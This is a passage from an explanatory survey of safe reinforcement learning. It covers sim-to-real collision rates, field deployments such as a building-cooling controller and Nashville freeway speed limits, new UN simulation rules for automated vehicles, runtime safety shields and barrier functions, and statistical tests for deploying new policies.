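He, Huang and colleagues ran only VIA on the real robot, so their trial cannot test whether simulation ranks policies correctly. VIA's collision rate was 1.7% in simulation and 8.0% in reality. These two rates are not enough to predict the real collision rate of a safer policy on a similar robot, say one that collides in 0.1% of simulated runs. If the real rate is always 4.7 times the simulated one, the policy will collide in about 0.5% of real runs. If the real rate is instead always 6.3 percentage points higher, it will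 collide in 6.4%. The two assumptions fit VIA's rates equally well, but their predictions differ by a factor of more than 13. Choosing between them would take real trials of policies whose simulated rates are already close to zero.

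## What field deployments of learned controllers relied on for safety

A controller in regular service can make millions of decisions, so its record could reveal violations too rare to appear in ten laboratory trials. But the best-documented deployments of reinforcement learning do not test whether a near-zero simulated cost can be trusted. One team had no accurate simulator to produce such a score. Another trained its policy in simulation but added hard limits because the policy could still break a safety rule.

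### Cooling two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested on two chiller plants, which cool the water that carries heat out of a building. One plant served a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run, aiming to use less energy.

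Each test lasted three months. Control alternated daily between BCOOLER and the plant's existing hand-written rules, so BCOOLER controlled each plant for about 45 days, or some 13,000 decisions. The university plant used 9% less energy under BCOOLER than under the rules, and the plant at the other site used 13% less.

The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, which it could never break, and 24 on later sensor readings, where the operators tolerated a small number of violations. At each decision it worked as follows:

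1. It drew about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 action constraints.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and the most extreme value that each constrained reading would reach.
3. It kept a combination only if μ + ασ ≤ u for every constrained reading with an upper limit u. Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread between them and α sets the degree of caution. With a limit of 10°C, an average of 9.5°C, a spread of 0.4°C and α = 2, the total is 10.3°C and the controller rejects the combination.
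4. It usually chose a remaining combination with low predicted energy use, and occasionally tried a more uncertain one to collect data.

The building's own management system then ran separate safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment. If BCOOLER found no safe action, it handed control back to the hand-written rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

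The team had no simulator that reproduced the plants accurately, so a simulated cost score played no part in the decision to deploy. They trained the networks on the plants' own records and retrained them every day. Luo and colleagues tested the networks before using them, and found that a network could predict the recorded data well while ignoring the controller's actions. The hand-written rules had rarely varied many of the settings, so the records contained little about the effects of changing them. The team therefore checked whether each network responded sensibly to changes such as moving a chiller's target temperature by half a degree.

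At one of the sites, BCOOLER violated the 24 sensor constraints about as often as the existing rule-based controller did. This is useful evidence because the two controllers ran the same plant on alternate days. But the comparison leaves out the first two hours after each handover, so it may miss problems caused by the switch itself. Some constraints were also so tight that both controllers violated them, and the team revised these with Trane, so the violation rates depended partly on where people set the limits during the experiment.

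### Speed limits on a Nashville freeway

The second deployment is closer to the case of a policy trained in simulation. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that sets the speed limits on 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24. The policy learned in a traffic simulator, on a seven-mile stretch with eight signs, and was deployed without further training. It has run around the clock since March 8, 2024, choosing new limits every 30 seconds. By the end of April it had made about 10 million decisions, affecting 8 million trips.

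The training reward included a safety term that encouraged a gradual reduction in speed before a traffic jam, but there was no separate safety cost with a cap. US traffic standards allow a drop of at most 10 miles per hour between consecutive signs when speed limits are stepped down, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policy could still violate this rule in tests. They therefore removed forbidden speed limits from the policy's options before it chose. If the next sign down the road shows 40, the policy can pick only 30, 40 or 50.

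Three further corrections adjust the speed limit after the policy chooses it. One keeps the posted limit close to the actual speed of traffic, and another enforces the legal maximum on each stretch of road. The third removes isolated peaks, so drivers who would have seen limits of 30, 60 and 50 see 30, 30 and 50 instead.

The team introduced the system in stages. It first tested the policy in simulation on the longer stretch, with several traffic jams and different shares of drivers obeying the signs. It then ran the complete system on live sensor data without letting it control the signs. The system began setting the limits on the signs only after both tests, and the traffic center's software still checks every limit against the constraints before posting it.

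In simulation, traffic moved better under the policy than under the algorithm originally installed on I-24, and speeds varied less, which the team treats as a sign of greater safety. But the deployment process that Zhang and colleagues describe includes no simulated cost return or cost limit.

They also recorded how often the corrections changed the policy's choice. The figures below exclude ten signs with a lower legal maximum, where one of the corrections is active whenever traffic flows freely.

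| Direction and period | Policy's choice used | Choice corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Eastbound, all day | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 86.6% | 13.4% |

The 57 signs made about 7.6 million decisions in the seven weeks of data, so a 2% share amounts to roughly 150,000 corrections. Most of them matched the limit to the speed of traffic, which the authority wanted partly so that drivers would understand the signs. A correction doesn't necessarily mean that the policy had proposed something dangerous. The table also counts a choice as the policy's own even if forbidden options had already been removed, so it doesn't show how often the network would have preferred a forbidden limit.

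Zhang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare the policy's observations in simulation and in real traffic, and found a larger gap between the two sets than within either. They conclude that the policy is robust to this mismatch because it needed few corrections. Needing few corrections is reasonable evidence that the policy usually follows the operating rules, but the paper gives no crash figures, so it doesn't establish that the road became safer. A Belgian study that Zhang and colleagues cite found 18% fewer injury crashes after variable speed limits came into use.

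A poor decision by this policy also has limited consequences, because the policy only sets the speed limits shown on signs, and drivers choose whether to obey them. The team assumed in training that only 5% of drivers would. A poor decision by a policy that steers a vehicle would affect the vehicle's movement directly.

### Cars and balloons

Reinforcement learning has also controlled vehicles on the same freeway. In November 2022, according to Zhang and colleagues, a team led by Jang ran learned controllers on 100 cars in the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing stop-and-go traffic. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller developed for I-24 using recorded vehicle trajectories and added information about traffic further ahead. Training on recorded traffic removes some of the mismatch that Zhang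 and colleagues measured. The main reported benefit is lower fuel use, which is weak evidence of how often cars came too close to each other.

The balloon company Loon deployed a policy trained in simulation across its working fleet. According to Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, the controller had to navigate with sparse wind measurements and faulty forecasts. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the deployment as, to the company's knowledge, the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system. The learned algorithm handled the most complex task in a larger navigation system. The deployment is good evidence that a useful skill learned in simulation can carry over to the stratosphere, but it does not by itself give a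 violation rate to compare with a simulated cost.

### What a clean operating record leaves open

In all of these systems, the policy is only one part of what determines safety. Suppose that a policy proposes an unsafe action with probability *q* per decision, and that the protections around it miss such an action with probability *m*. The rate of unsafe actions that reach the equipment is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = q \times m.$$

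If a policy proposes an unsafe action once in 100 decisions and the protections miss one in 10,000 of those actions, one decision in a million is unsafe. The rate is the same for a policy that proposes an unsafe action once in 10,000 decisions, with protections that miss one in 100. Moving the first policy to a site with the weaker protections would make unsafe actions 100 times as frequent, and this increase could not have been predicted from its operating record.

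An operator can separate the two factors by recording what the policy proposes before anything corrects it, as the I-24 team partly did. Running the policy on live data without giving it control is a safe way to collect this record. But the test then covers only situations that the old controller produced, so it misses any unfamiliar ones that the policy's own decisions would lead to.

Tests that last months can also miss slow changes. Luo and colleagues ran theirs between the warm and cool seasons, when the weather varied. They note that chillers lose capacity over months or years as dirt and minerals build up, and that temperature sensors drift. Three months of data capture little of these changes, although BCOOLER's daily retraining could help it adapt to them.

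Published deployments are also a selective sample. Operators are unlikely to install a controller that looked unsafe in preliminary tests, and they have little reason to publish details about it. Incidents during operation may also go unreported unless a regulator requires disclosure. Successful deployments therefore show that some learned controllers work well with their protections in place, but they don't show what share of candidate controllers would.

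### When assessors accept a simulated result

Regulators of self-driving cars have had to decide what a manufacturer must prove about a simulator before they accept its results. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules are identical under two international agreements and had support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain. An official involved in the work expected them to take effect in January 2027.

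Under the older agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The text under this agreement is UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Under the second agreement, each country has to write the rules into its own law. A country can decline if it states its reasons, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

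The detailed guidance is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the responsible working party reviewed a draft in September 2026. The forum is due to consider it in November and may adopt it in March 2027.

Elliot London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, summarizes the draft regulation as it stood before the vote. A manufacturer must describe each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the models and software used with it), including the conditions it is suitable for, its limitations, its assumptions and its sources of uncertainty. The manufacturer must also document numerical estimates of error, compare simulated results with real tests and explain any discrepancies. All of this must form a traceable chain from the simulation to the claim that the vehicle is safe.

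London works for rFpro, a company that sells simulation software and benefits if manufacturers consider it essential. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States and criticized the draft, describes similar demands. It called the section on simulation "extremely prescriptive" and objected that the section even covered individual staff's qualifications. It also complained that the draft sets no benchmark for sufficient validation. London confirms that the draft prescribes no level of accuracy and requires only that quality be proportionate to the risk.

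Both accounts describe rules that set strict requirements for evidence but leave what counts as passing to judgment. This fits the regulation's general design, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. That evidence includes results from simulation and from tests on tracks and public roads.

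Negotiators were still tightening the simulation requirements shortly before the vote. An amendment of June 10, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed an explicit requirement to document every toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission had earlier proposed guidance that any virtual confirmatory tests by the assessor should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

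These rules apply to road vehicles, so no laboratory has to follow them when it publishes a benchmark score. They still give a useful picture of what is missing when someone offers a near-zero cost on SafetyPointGoal1 as evidence about a real robot:

| What the draft asks for | What the benchmark score would need |
|---|---|
| Scope of the toolchain | A list of the robots, floors and obstacles that the simulator represents accurately |
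| Limitations and assumptions | A statement that the lidar passes through objects and that hitting the vase has no cost |
| Numerical error estimates | Measured differences in mass, damping and stopping distance between the simulated and real robots |
| Comparison with real tests | Real runs of the same policy, with an explanation of any difference in cost |
| Link to the safety claim | An argument that connects cost return to physical harm, including harms the cost omits |

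Safety-Gymnasium's documentation already describes the lidar and the vase, but there still seem to be no real runs of the standard task. An assessor would need to compare real runs with simulated ones and also know why the results differ. Kadian and colleagues could correct their simulator once they knew that its robots slid along walls. An assessor who didn't know why He, Huang and colleagues' Jackal had extra collisions could not tell whether the increase would be larger in another building.

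The new rules also address unreported incidents by requiring manufacturers to monitor performance in service and report certain events. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that the draft's reporting thresholds were too broad. An injury would count if it received medical attention, which might include getting a bandage at a pharmacy. Broad thresholds create more work and more trivial reports, but they leave manufacturers less room to decide which events matter.

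Regulators working on other UN vehicle rules are considering virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones, but they have not yet settled how accurate a simulator must be. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on the subject left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved, and participants proposed another for January.

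## Checks on the policy's actions at run time

BCOOLER and the I-24 speed limits both depended on checks outside the policy. Many of these checks were fixed rules, but a shield can also predict an action's effects before the system carries it out. Kwon and colleagues added a predictive shield, without retraining, to the diabetes policies that had controlled glucose less well in new patients.

### A shield for insulin doses

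At each decision, the policy assigns a probability to each combination of insulin dose and meal size. The shield adjusts these probabilities as follows:

1. It takes the insulin doses with the highest probabilities and pairs each with every meal size.
2. A neural network forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair. The network adapts to the patient by fitting a set of weights to recent readings.
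3. The shield penalizes a pair if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above a threshold set somewhat below 180. The target range is 70 to 180, so both thresholds leave a margin for forecast errors.
4. If glucose is already below 60, the shield ignores the forecasts and pushes the policy towards a rescue meal, such as 15 grams of carbohydrate, and away from insulin.

The new probabilities are

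$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)},$$

where M is −5, −10 or −15 for a penalized action and 0 for one the shield leaves alone. Kwon and colleagues chose the penalty separately for each algorithm on validation data. They describe the rescue as forced, but their appendix implements it as a boost to the meal and a penalty on insulin, which makes it very likely but not certain.

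### Where the shield helped

The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, where time in range rose by 14.15 percentage points for PPO-Lagrangian and 13.54 for CPO. The table shows these and some weaker results. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean.

| Condition | Algorithm | Time in range with shield | Change in time in range (points) | Change in variability (points) |
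|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2, pump | PPO-Lagrangian | 93.0% | +14.15 | −5.50 |
| Type 2, pump | CPO | 95.1% | +13.54 | −6.68 |
| Type 2, no pump | CRPO | 85.6% | +11.80 | −7.28 |
| Type 2, no pump | PPO-Lagrangian | 81.8% | +4.46 | +4.39 |
| Type 2, no pump | RCPO | 80.3% | +0.93 | +4.95 |
| Type 2, no pump | TRPO-Lagrangian | 73.4% | +0.67 | +5.49 |
| Type 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 85.6% | +8.05 | −3.21 |
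| Type 1 | CUP | 73.3% | −0.22 | −0.72 |

Across the eight algorithms, the average gain was 7.8 points for type 2 with a pump, 4.5 for type 1 and 4.4 for type 2 without a pump. CRPO's large gain without a pump calls for caution because its standard deviation across seeds is 0.00 on every measure, which probably means the result comes from a single training run.

Kwon and colleagues think the rescue meals explain the greater variability, because food makes glucose rise suddenly. The event rates fit this explanation. For TRPO-Lagrangian without a pump, the shield cut the hypoglycemia rate from 20.8% to 14.0%, which is still far from safe, and raised the hyperglycemia rate from 0.7% to 3.6%.

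The shield also can't turn a bad policy into a good one, because it only reweights the policy's own probabilities. Even with the shield, PCPO, which had never learned to control glucose, kept patients in range less than half the time.

A simpler shield with fixed rules suspended insulin when glucose was both below 100 and falling, forced a rescue meal below 70, and forced a dose above 250 if little insulin was still active. With PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 diabetes, it cut hypoglycemia from 13.3% to 3.5%, but raised hyperglycemia from 2.0% to 14.2% and reduced time in range by more than five points. The predictive shield achieved a much better balance, but the fixed rules were better at preventing low glucose, the more dangerous error. With CPO in type 1 diabetes, they cut hypoglycemia to 1.8%, compared with 5.5% for the predictive shield.

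The predictive shield intervened in 28% of PPO-Lagrangian's decisions, so the shield provided much of the safety. It also made the evaluation about 41 times slower. That may be acceptable for a system that decides every five minutes, but a robot that decides 20 times a second would need a much faster check.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee against hypoglycemia. Let G be the patient's true glucose after an action *a*, and Ĝ the forecast. They assume that for any action,

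$$\Pr\Big(\max_{\tau}\big[\hat G_\tau(a)-G_\tau(a)\big]\le \varepsilon\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

where τ runs over the two-hour horizon. In other words, the forecast is too high by more than ε at any point with a probability of at most α. If the shield's lower threshold is 70 + ε, the theorem states that any permitted action keeps glucose at 70 or above for two hours with a probability of at least 1 − α. With ε = 10, a permitted action has a forecast that never drops below 80. If that forecast is at most 10 too high, true glucose never drops below 70.

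The 10 mg/dL margin is about twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error of 4.4 on held-out days of simulated data. The mean absolute error was 2.8 on those days, but on the study's unseen test set it ranged from 8.1 for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30.0 for children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. A margin of 10 is unlikely to cover most overestimates when the average error is 30, though these averages don't determine α, because only forecasts that are too high threaten the guarantee. The paper gives no measured value of α, so the theorem doesn't provide a probability of safety for any group of patients.

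The working shield also differs from the one in the theorem. A penalized action keeps some probability. If the policy gives 90% to a flagged action and 10% to an unflagged one, a penalty of −5 leaves the flagged action with 5.7%, and a penalty of −10 leaves it with 0.04%. If the shield flags every pair it screens, the penalties leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Doses that the policy rated as less likely receive no forecast, and therefore no forecast-based penalty, so their share of the probability rises.

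The shield switches off prediction when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small amounts of noise in that range led to repeated, unnecessary rescue meals. The policy can still recommend insulin, without any forecast of its effect, when glucose is between 70 and 80.

The guarantee also applies to each decision separately. A week contains 2,016 decisions, so even if α were 1%, the theorem would allow hypoglycemia to follow about 20 of them on average. Several of those decisions could belong to the same episode.

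### An error rate that rises among permitted actions

The shield selects actions using the same forecasts whose error rate is α, so the permitted actions can be riskier than α suggests. Suppose it screens 1,000 candidate actions when glucose is already falling fast, and 900 would cause hypoglycemia while 100 would be safe. The forecast is too high by more than 10 for 5% of each group, so α = 0.05.

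| | Dangerous actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 900 | 100 |
| Forecast more than 10 too high | 45 | 5 |
| Permitted by the shield | 45 | 100 |

The shield blocks the dangerous actions except for the 45 with badly wrong forecasts. If it permits all 100 safe actions, then 45 of the 145 permitted actions, or 31%, are dangerous. Dangerous permitted actions make up only 4.5% of all candidates, which is within α, but the patient receives one of the permitted actions. In general,

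$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{permitted}) \le \frac{\alpha}{\Pr(\text{permitted})}.$$

When the patient is stable and 990 of the 1,000 candidates are safe, the same 5% error rate lets through an average of 0.5 dangerous actions, or 0.05% of those permitted. The protection is therefore weakest when most of the available actions are dangerous.

The theorem avoids this problem only if the error rate stays below α in each situation, given all the information behind the forecast. That condition fails in this example, since 50 of the 145 permitted actions have forecasts that are too high by more than 10. An error rate measured over a whole test set is an average, so it can't show that the condition holds.

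### Control barrier functions

Robotics researchers often use a check that needs no long forecast. A control barrier function (CBF) assigns a number h(x) to each state x, with h ≥ 0 in the safe states. In a navigation task, h could be the distance to the nearest hazard minus a margin. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that requiring h never to decrease would be too restrictive, because the robot could never approach anything. The usual condition limits how fast h may fall:

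$$\dot h(x) \ge -k\,h(x).$$

The gain *k* is a positive constant. With k = 2 per second, a robot half a meter outside the margin may approach at up to 1 meter per second. At 10 centimeters the limit is 0.2 meters per second, and at the margin itself the robot may not move any closer. A system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition never leaves it.

The filter replaces the policy's action *a* with the closest one that satisfies the condition:

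$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u-a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -k\,h(x).$$

Here f describes how the state changes on its own and g describes how the control changes it. The filter needs both functions, the current state and a suitable h. Guerrier and colleagues note that h is often difficult to construct and that model errors affect the basic method's guarantee.

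Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, point out that a robot moving towards an obstacle may have too much momentum for any available acceleration to satisfy the constraint. Their filter then permits a violation but penalizes its size, so the filter can always return an action.

Disturbances can make a filter fail even if the rest of the model is right. In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) simulated a vehicle subject to short, strong disturbances. Filters designed for disturbances below a fixed size allowed collisions when the peaks exceeded that size. Their own filter is designed for disturbances whose total effort over time is limited, and it avoided collisions in the runs they show. They also tested it on a Unitree Go2 robot that had to avoid a flying Crazyflie drone. Their guarantee covers the exact barrier function, but the filter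 uses a neural network approximation, which they check only by experiment.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead at every decision. It searches for a safe sequence of controls whose first step is as close as possible to the policy's action *a*:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=F(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathcal S,\quad x_N\in\mathcal S_{\text{end}}.$$

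F is a model that predicts the next state, and 𝒮 is the set of safe states. 𝒮_end contains states in which a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car. The filter executes only the first control and then plans again.

This filter doesn't need a barrier function, but its model has to stay accurate for N steps and it needs a reliable safe end state. The diabetes shield forecasts two hours ahead but has no end condition, so it can permit an action that leaves glucose at 81 and falling when the forecast ends.

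*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a filter for Safety-Gymnasium's two-wheeled Car robot that checks simulated runs. The filter provably works because stopping is a known safe end state in those tasks. A learned filter significantly reduced violations during training but has no such proof. On a real robot, the Car filter would also need the true stopping distance, and stopping would be safe only if nothing could run into the robot.

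In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), adding the filter to the method reduced a car's average heading error by 41.7% and its average sideways deviation from its path by 26.0% during an 18-second drift. These figures show better control, but they don't measure safety violations.

### What a filter does to the policy's simulated cost

If a filter runs during a test, the measured cost reflects the policy and the filter together. A policy could choose actions that would lead into a hazard in every episode and still score 0 if the filter always blocked them.

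Training with a safety filter can produce a policy that is unsafe without it. Gadipudi and colleagues trained simulated robots with soft actor-critic (SAC) while a control barrier function (CBF) filter corrected their actions. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had turned many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so dangerous proposals were followed by good outcomes and the learning algorithm overestimated their value. The filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contained no examples of escaping from one.

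As a remedy, the team trained the policy on the actions that the robots actually carried out, and to imitate the filter in artificial states close to a collision. With local sensing, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without a filter. But each network ran only 100 episodes per setting, so the 95% upper limit on its collision rate in any one setting is about 3%. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7–8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. The team also flew up to five Crazyflie quadrotors without a filter.

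Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on how far imperfect imitation can take a robot past its safety margin, assuming the robot can change its velocity instantly. If the policy never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than ν, the robot never goes more than ν/k past the margin. With k = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 meters per second, the limit is 5 centimeters. But training controls ν only in the states it samples, so their bound on the probability of a collision assumes that those samples cover the states the robots meet in deployment.

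If a filter is added only after training, the policy's earlier score still describes the policy alone. But the combined system needs its own test, because the filter can take the robot into states that the policy rarely visited. Jin and colleagues warn that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck. In *FAITH* (2026), a learned filter paired with PPO kept the system safe 99.98% of the time in one environment and 100% in another. But when PPO did not train through the filter, reward fell because the policy had not adapted to the corrections.

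A laboratory that reports near-zero cost with a filter should also report the cost without the filter and how often the filter changed the policy's action. A cost of 0 would depend much more on the filter's model if the filter corrected 30% of decisions than if it corrected 0.1%.

### Whether the shield's model is easier to trust

The main argument for shields is that they move trust from a complicated policy to a simpler model that engineers can check. In Jin and colleagues' shield, for example, the model lists which states can follow each action, without probabilities or rewards. The shield permits an action only if a fallback controller can keep the system safe starting from any state that might follow. If the list is complete and the fallback works, a system that starts in a state the fallback covers never violates the constraint, however bad the policy is. Jin and colleagues assume that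 someone supplies both the model and the fallback, and they tested the method only in grid worlds.

This argument is weaker for learned shields, which aren't necessarily smaller than the policies they check. The diabetes forecaster has 389,500 parameters, whereas the hidden layers of the policy network have about 5,100. Learned filters can also be hard to check. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a learned filter for a real vehicle on a closed course. The exact set of safe states was too hard to calculate, so the researchers judged their networks against a larger network trained on more data. But anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with what happens next, so a hospital could measure the errors on every patient before allowing the system to recommend a dose.

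The main argument against shields is that their models can fail under the same shift as the policy. Suppose a policy proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 decisions and its shield misses one in 100 of those, so one decision in 100,000 is unsafe. If a new environment makes both error rates ten times higher, one decision in 1,000 is unsafe, a hundredfold increase. The diabetes forecaster's errors grew considerably on unseen data. Kwon and colleagues themselves warn against relying too much on shields whose models may fail under unfamiliar disturbances.

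A shield's model can be inaccurate and still prevent harm if it is cautious enough. Suppose a simulated robot coasts 20 centimeters after its motor stops and the real one coasts 35. A shield built on the simulator's physics would let the real robot slide 15 centimeters into a hazard, just as the policy might. A shield that assumed the longest plausible coasting distance would stop the robot in time, though the robot would have to drive more slowly. Engineers can often establish that distance with a few measurements, but they have no equally simple way to find out how badly a child's body could respond to insulin.

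Data from the real system can also correct a shield's model. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, a puck-hitting robot arm violated its limit in 29% of real shots when it relied only on simulated safety scores, and in none when it corrected those scores with results from its real shots.

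## Statistical tests on data from the real system

Engineers can also use data from the real system to decide whether to run a new policy at all. Measuring the policy's real cost directly means running it, which exposes people and equipment to a policy that may be unsafe. Tangri and Calliess avoid this with Dejavu, a test based on episodes already recorded on the same system under a safe policy. Dejavu estimates the cost the new policy would have incurred, and lets it take over only if an upper bound on that cost is below the limit.

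### Reweighting recorded costs

The two policies choose each action at different rates, but the system responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it. If the new policy is twice as likely to take an action, Dejavu doubles the weight of the costs that followed it. This is importance weighting, which Uesato and colleagues applied to hard starting poses rather than actions.

Take a robot that makes two decisions per episode. Each time it either makes a detour around a hazard or cuts through it at a cost of 1. The safe policy cuts through 20% of the time and the new policy 40%. Each cut therefore multiplies the weight by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each detour multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The safe policy would record these episodes in a typical 100:

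| Recorded actions | Episodes | Weight after step 1 | Weight after step 2 | Reweighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, detour | 64 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Detour, cut | 16 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cut, detour | 16 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cut, cut | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The reweighted costs add up to 80, an average of 0.8 per episode. This is exactly the new policy's expected cost, although the recorded episodes averaged only 0.4. The cost of the first step is multiplied by only the first weight, because the second action cannot have caused it.

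This calculation doesn't need a simulator, because the recorded costs already reflect the real floor's friction and the motors' delays. Besides those costs, the engineer needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action, which the networks compute.

Long episodes are harder because the weights multiply. If the new policy were 1% more likely than the old one to take each of 1,000 recorded actions, the final weight would be about 21,000, and a few such episodes could determine the whole estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, warns that multiplying the weights can give the estimate very high variance.

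Dejavu limits the problem by penalizing the new policy during training for departing from the safe one. It also caps each cumulative weight, at about 2.72 in the experiments. Capping can only make the new policy look safer than it is. In the example, the cap would reduce the last row from 6 to 4.72 and the average from 0.80 to 0.75.

### A bound that stays valid at every sample size

An engineer who checks an ordinary 95% bound after every batch of episodes, and stops at the first favorable result, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Dejavu instead uses a betting scheme that allows for repeated checks. Let Y be an episode's reweighted cost divided by its largest possible value, and m the cost limit on the same scale. An imaginary bettor starts with a capital of 1, which changes after each episode:

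$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_n\,(m-Y_n)\big).$$

The bettor chooses the stake λ_n before seeing episode *n*. Capital grows after a cost below the limit and shrinks after a cost above it. If the new policy's true average cost is at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A capital of 20 is therefore enough to reject the hypothesis that the policy is unsafe, with an error probability of at most 5%, no matter how often the engineer checks the results.

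The complete test has four steps:

1. The engineer trains a candidate policy in simulation and freezes it.
2. The test reweights the episodes that the safe policy has recorded so far.
3. If the upper bound is still above the limit, the safe policy keeps working and records more episodes, 32 at a time in the navigation experiment.
4. The candidate takes over once the bound falls below the limit. Dejavu rejects it after 1,024 additional episodes, or earlier if it is unlikely to pass.

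### Dividing the error allowance

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) calculates confidence bounds on the reward of a policy that has not yet run. Their later *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) uses such bounds to decide which policies to accept. Its method, HCPI, finds a candidate policy with a fifth of the data and tests it on the rest, because a policy chosen for doing well on some data will tend to look too good on the same data. An operator who keeps improving a policy will run many tests, and their chances of error add up.

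HCPI's guarantee covers one test at a time. The original paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over *k* rounds was at most 2δ, where δ is the error allowed per test. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to *k*δ. With δ = 0.05, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

Dejavu divides a fixed allowance, 0.075 in the experiments, over an unlimited number of tests. Half goes to the first safe policy's time in service, a sixth to the second's, a twelfth to the third's, and so on. These fractions, 1/((i+1)(i+2)) for i = 0, 1, 2, ..., add up to 1.

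Each share covers every candidate tested while one safe policy is in use. The first candidate gets an error allowance of 0.01875. If it fails, the next gets 0.0094 and the one after that 0.0031. If the first candidate passes, its allowance carries over, and the next test gets 0.0271.

The error allowance can be carried over after a policy is accepted because the guarantee concerns only whether an unsafe policy is ever deployed. If the accepted policy is safe, its test made no such error and the allowance is still available. If it is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors make no difference to it. The experiments allow another 0.025 for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe, so the total chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most 10%.

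Dejavu's guarantee holds only if test results do not influence the next candidate while the same safe policy is running. Dejavu can reuse the recorded episodes after a rejection, but the guarantee no longer holds if an engineer adjusts the training in response to the rejection and tests again on those episodes.

### Experiments with simulated production systems

Tangri and Calliess call the system on which the policy will finally run the "production" environment. In all three of their experiments it was another simulator, so Dejavu has no results from a physical robot. They deliberately made each training simulator too optimistic:

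| Task | What produces a cost | Limit (discounted) | How production differed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger; mass up to 10% lower; damping up to 20% lower |
| PointGoal | Being in a hazard or by a wall | 8 | Motors 10–30% stronger; mass from 10% lower to 5% higher; damping 10–35% lower; each action delayed by one step |
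| IcyLake | Standing on an icy tile of a 4 × 4 grid | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

Each method was run with 20 random seeds, and every policy's true cost was estimated from separate production episodes. CPO, which learned directly in production, earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit. Dejavu, HCPI and SPiDR, which penalizes actions on which its simulators disagree, all stayed safe. Dejavu earned the most reward of these three, while HCPI barely improved on the initial policy.

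The production data came at a price:

| Method | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | 9.57 million steps | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
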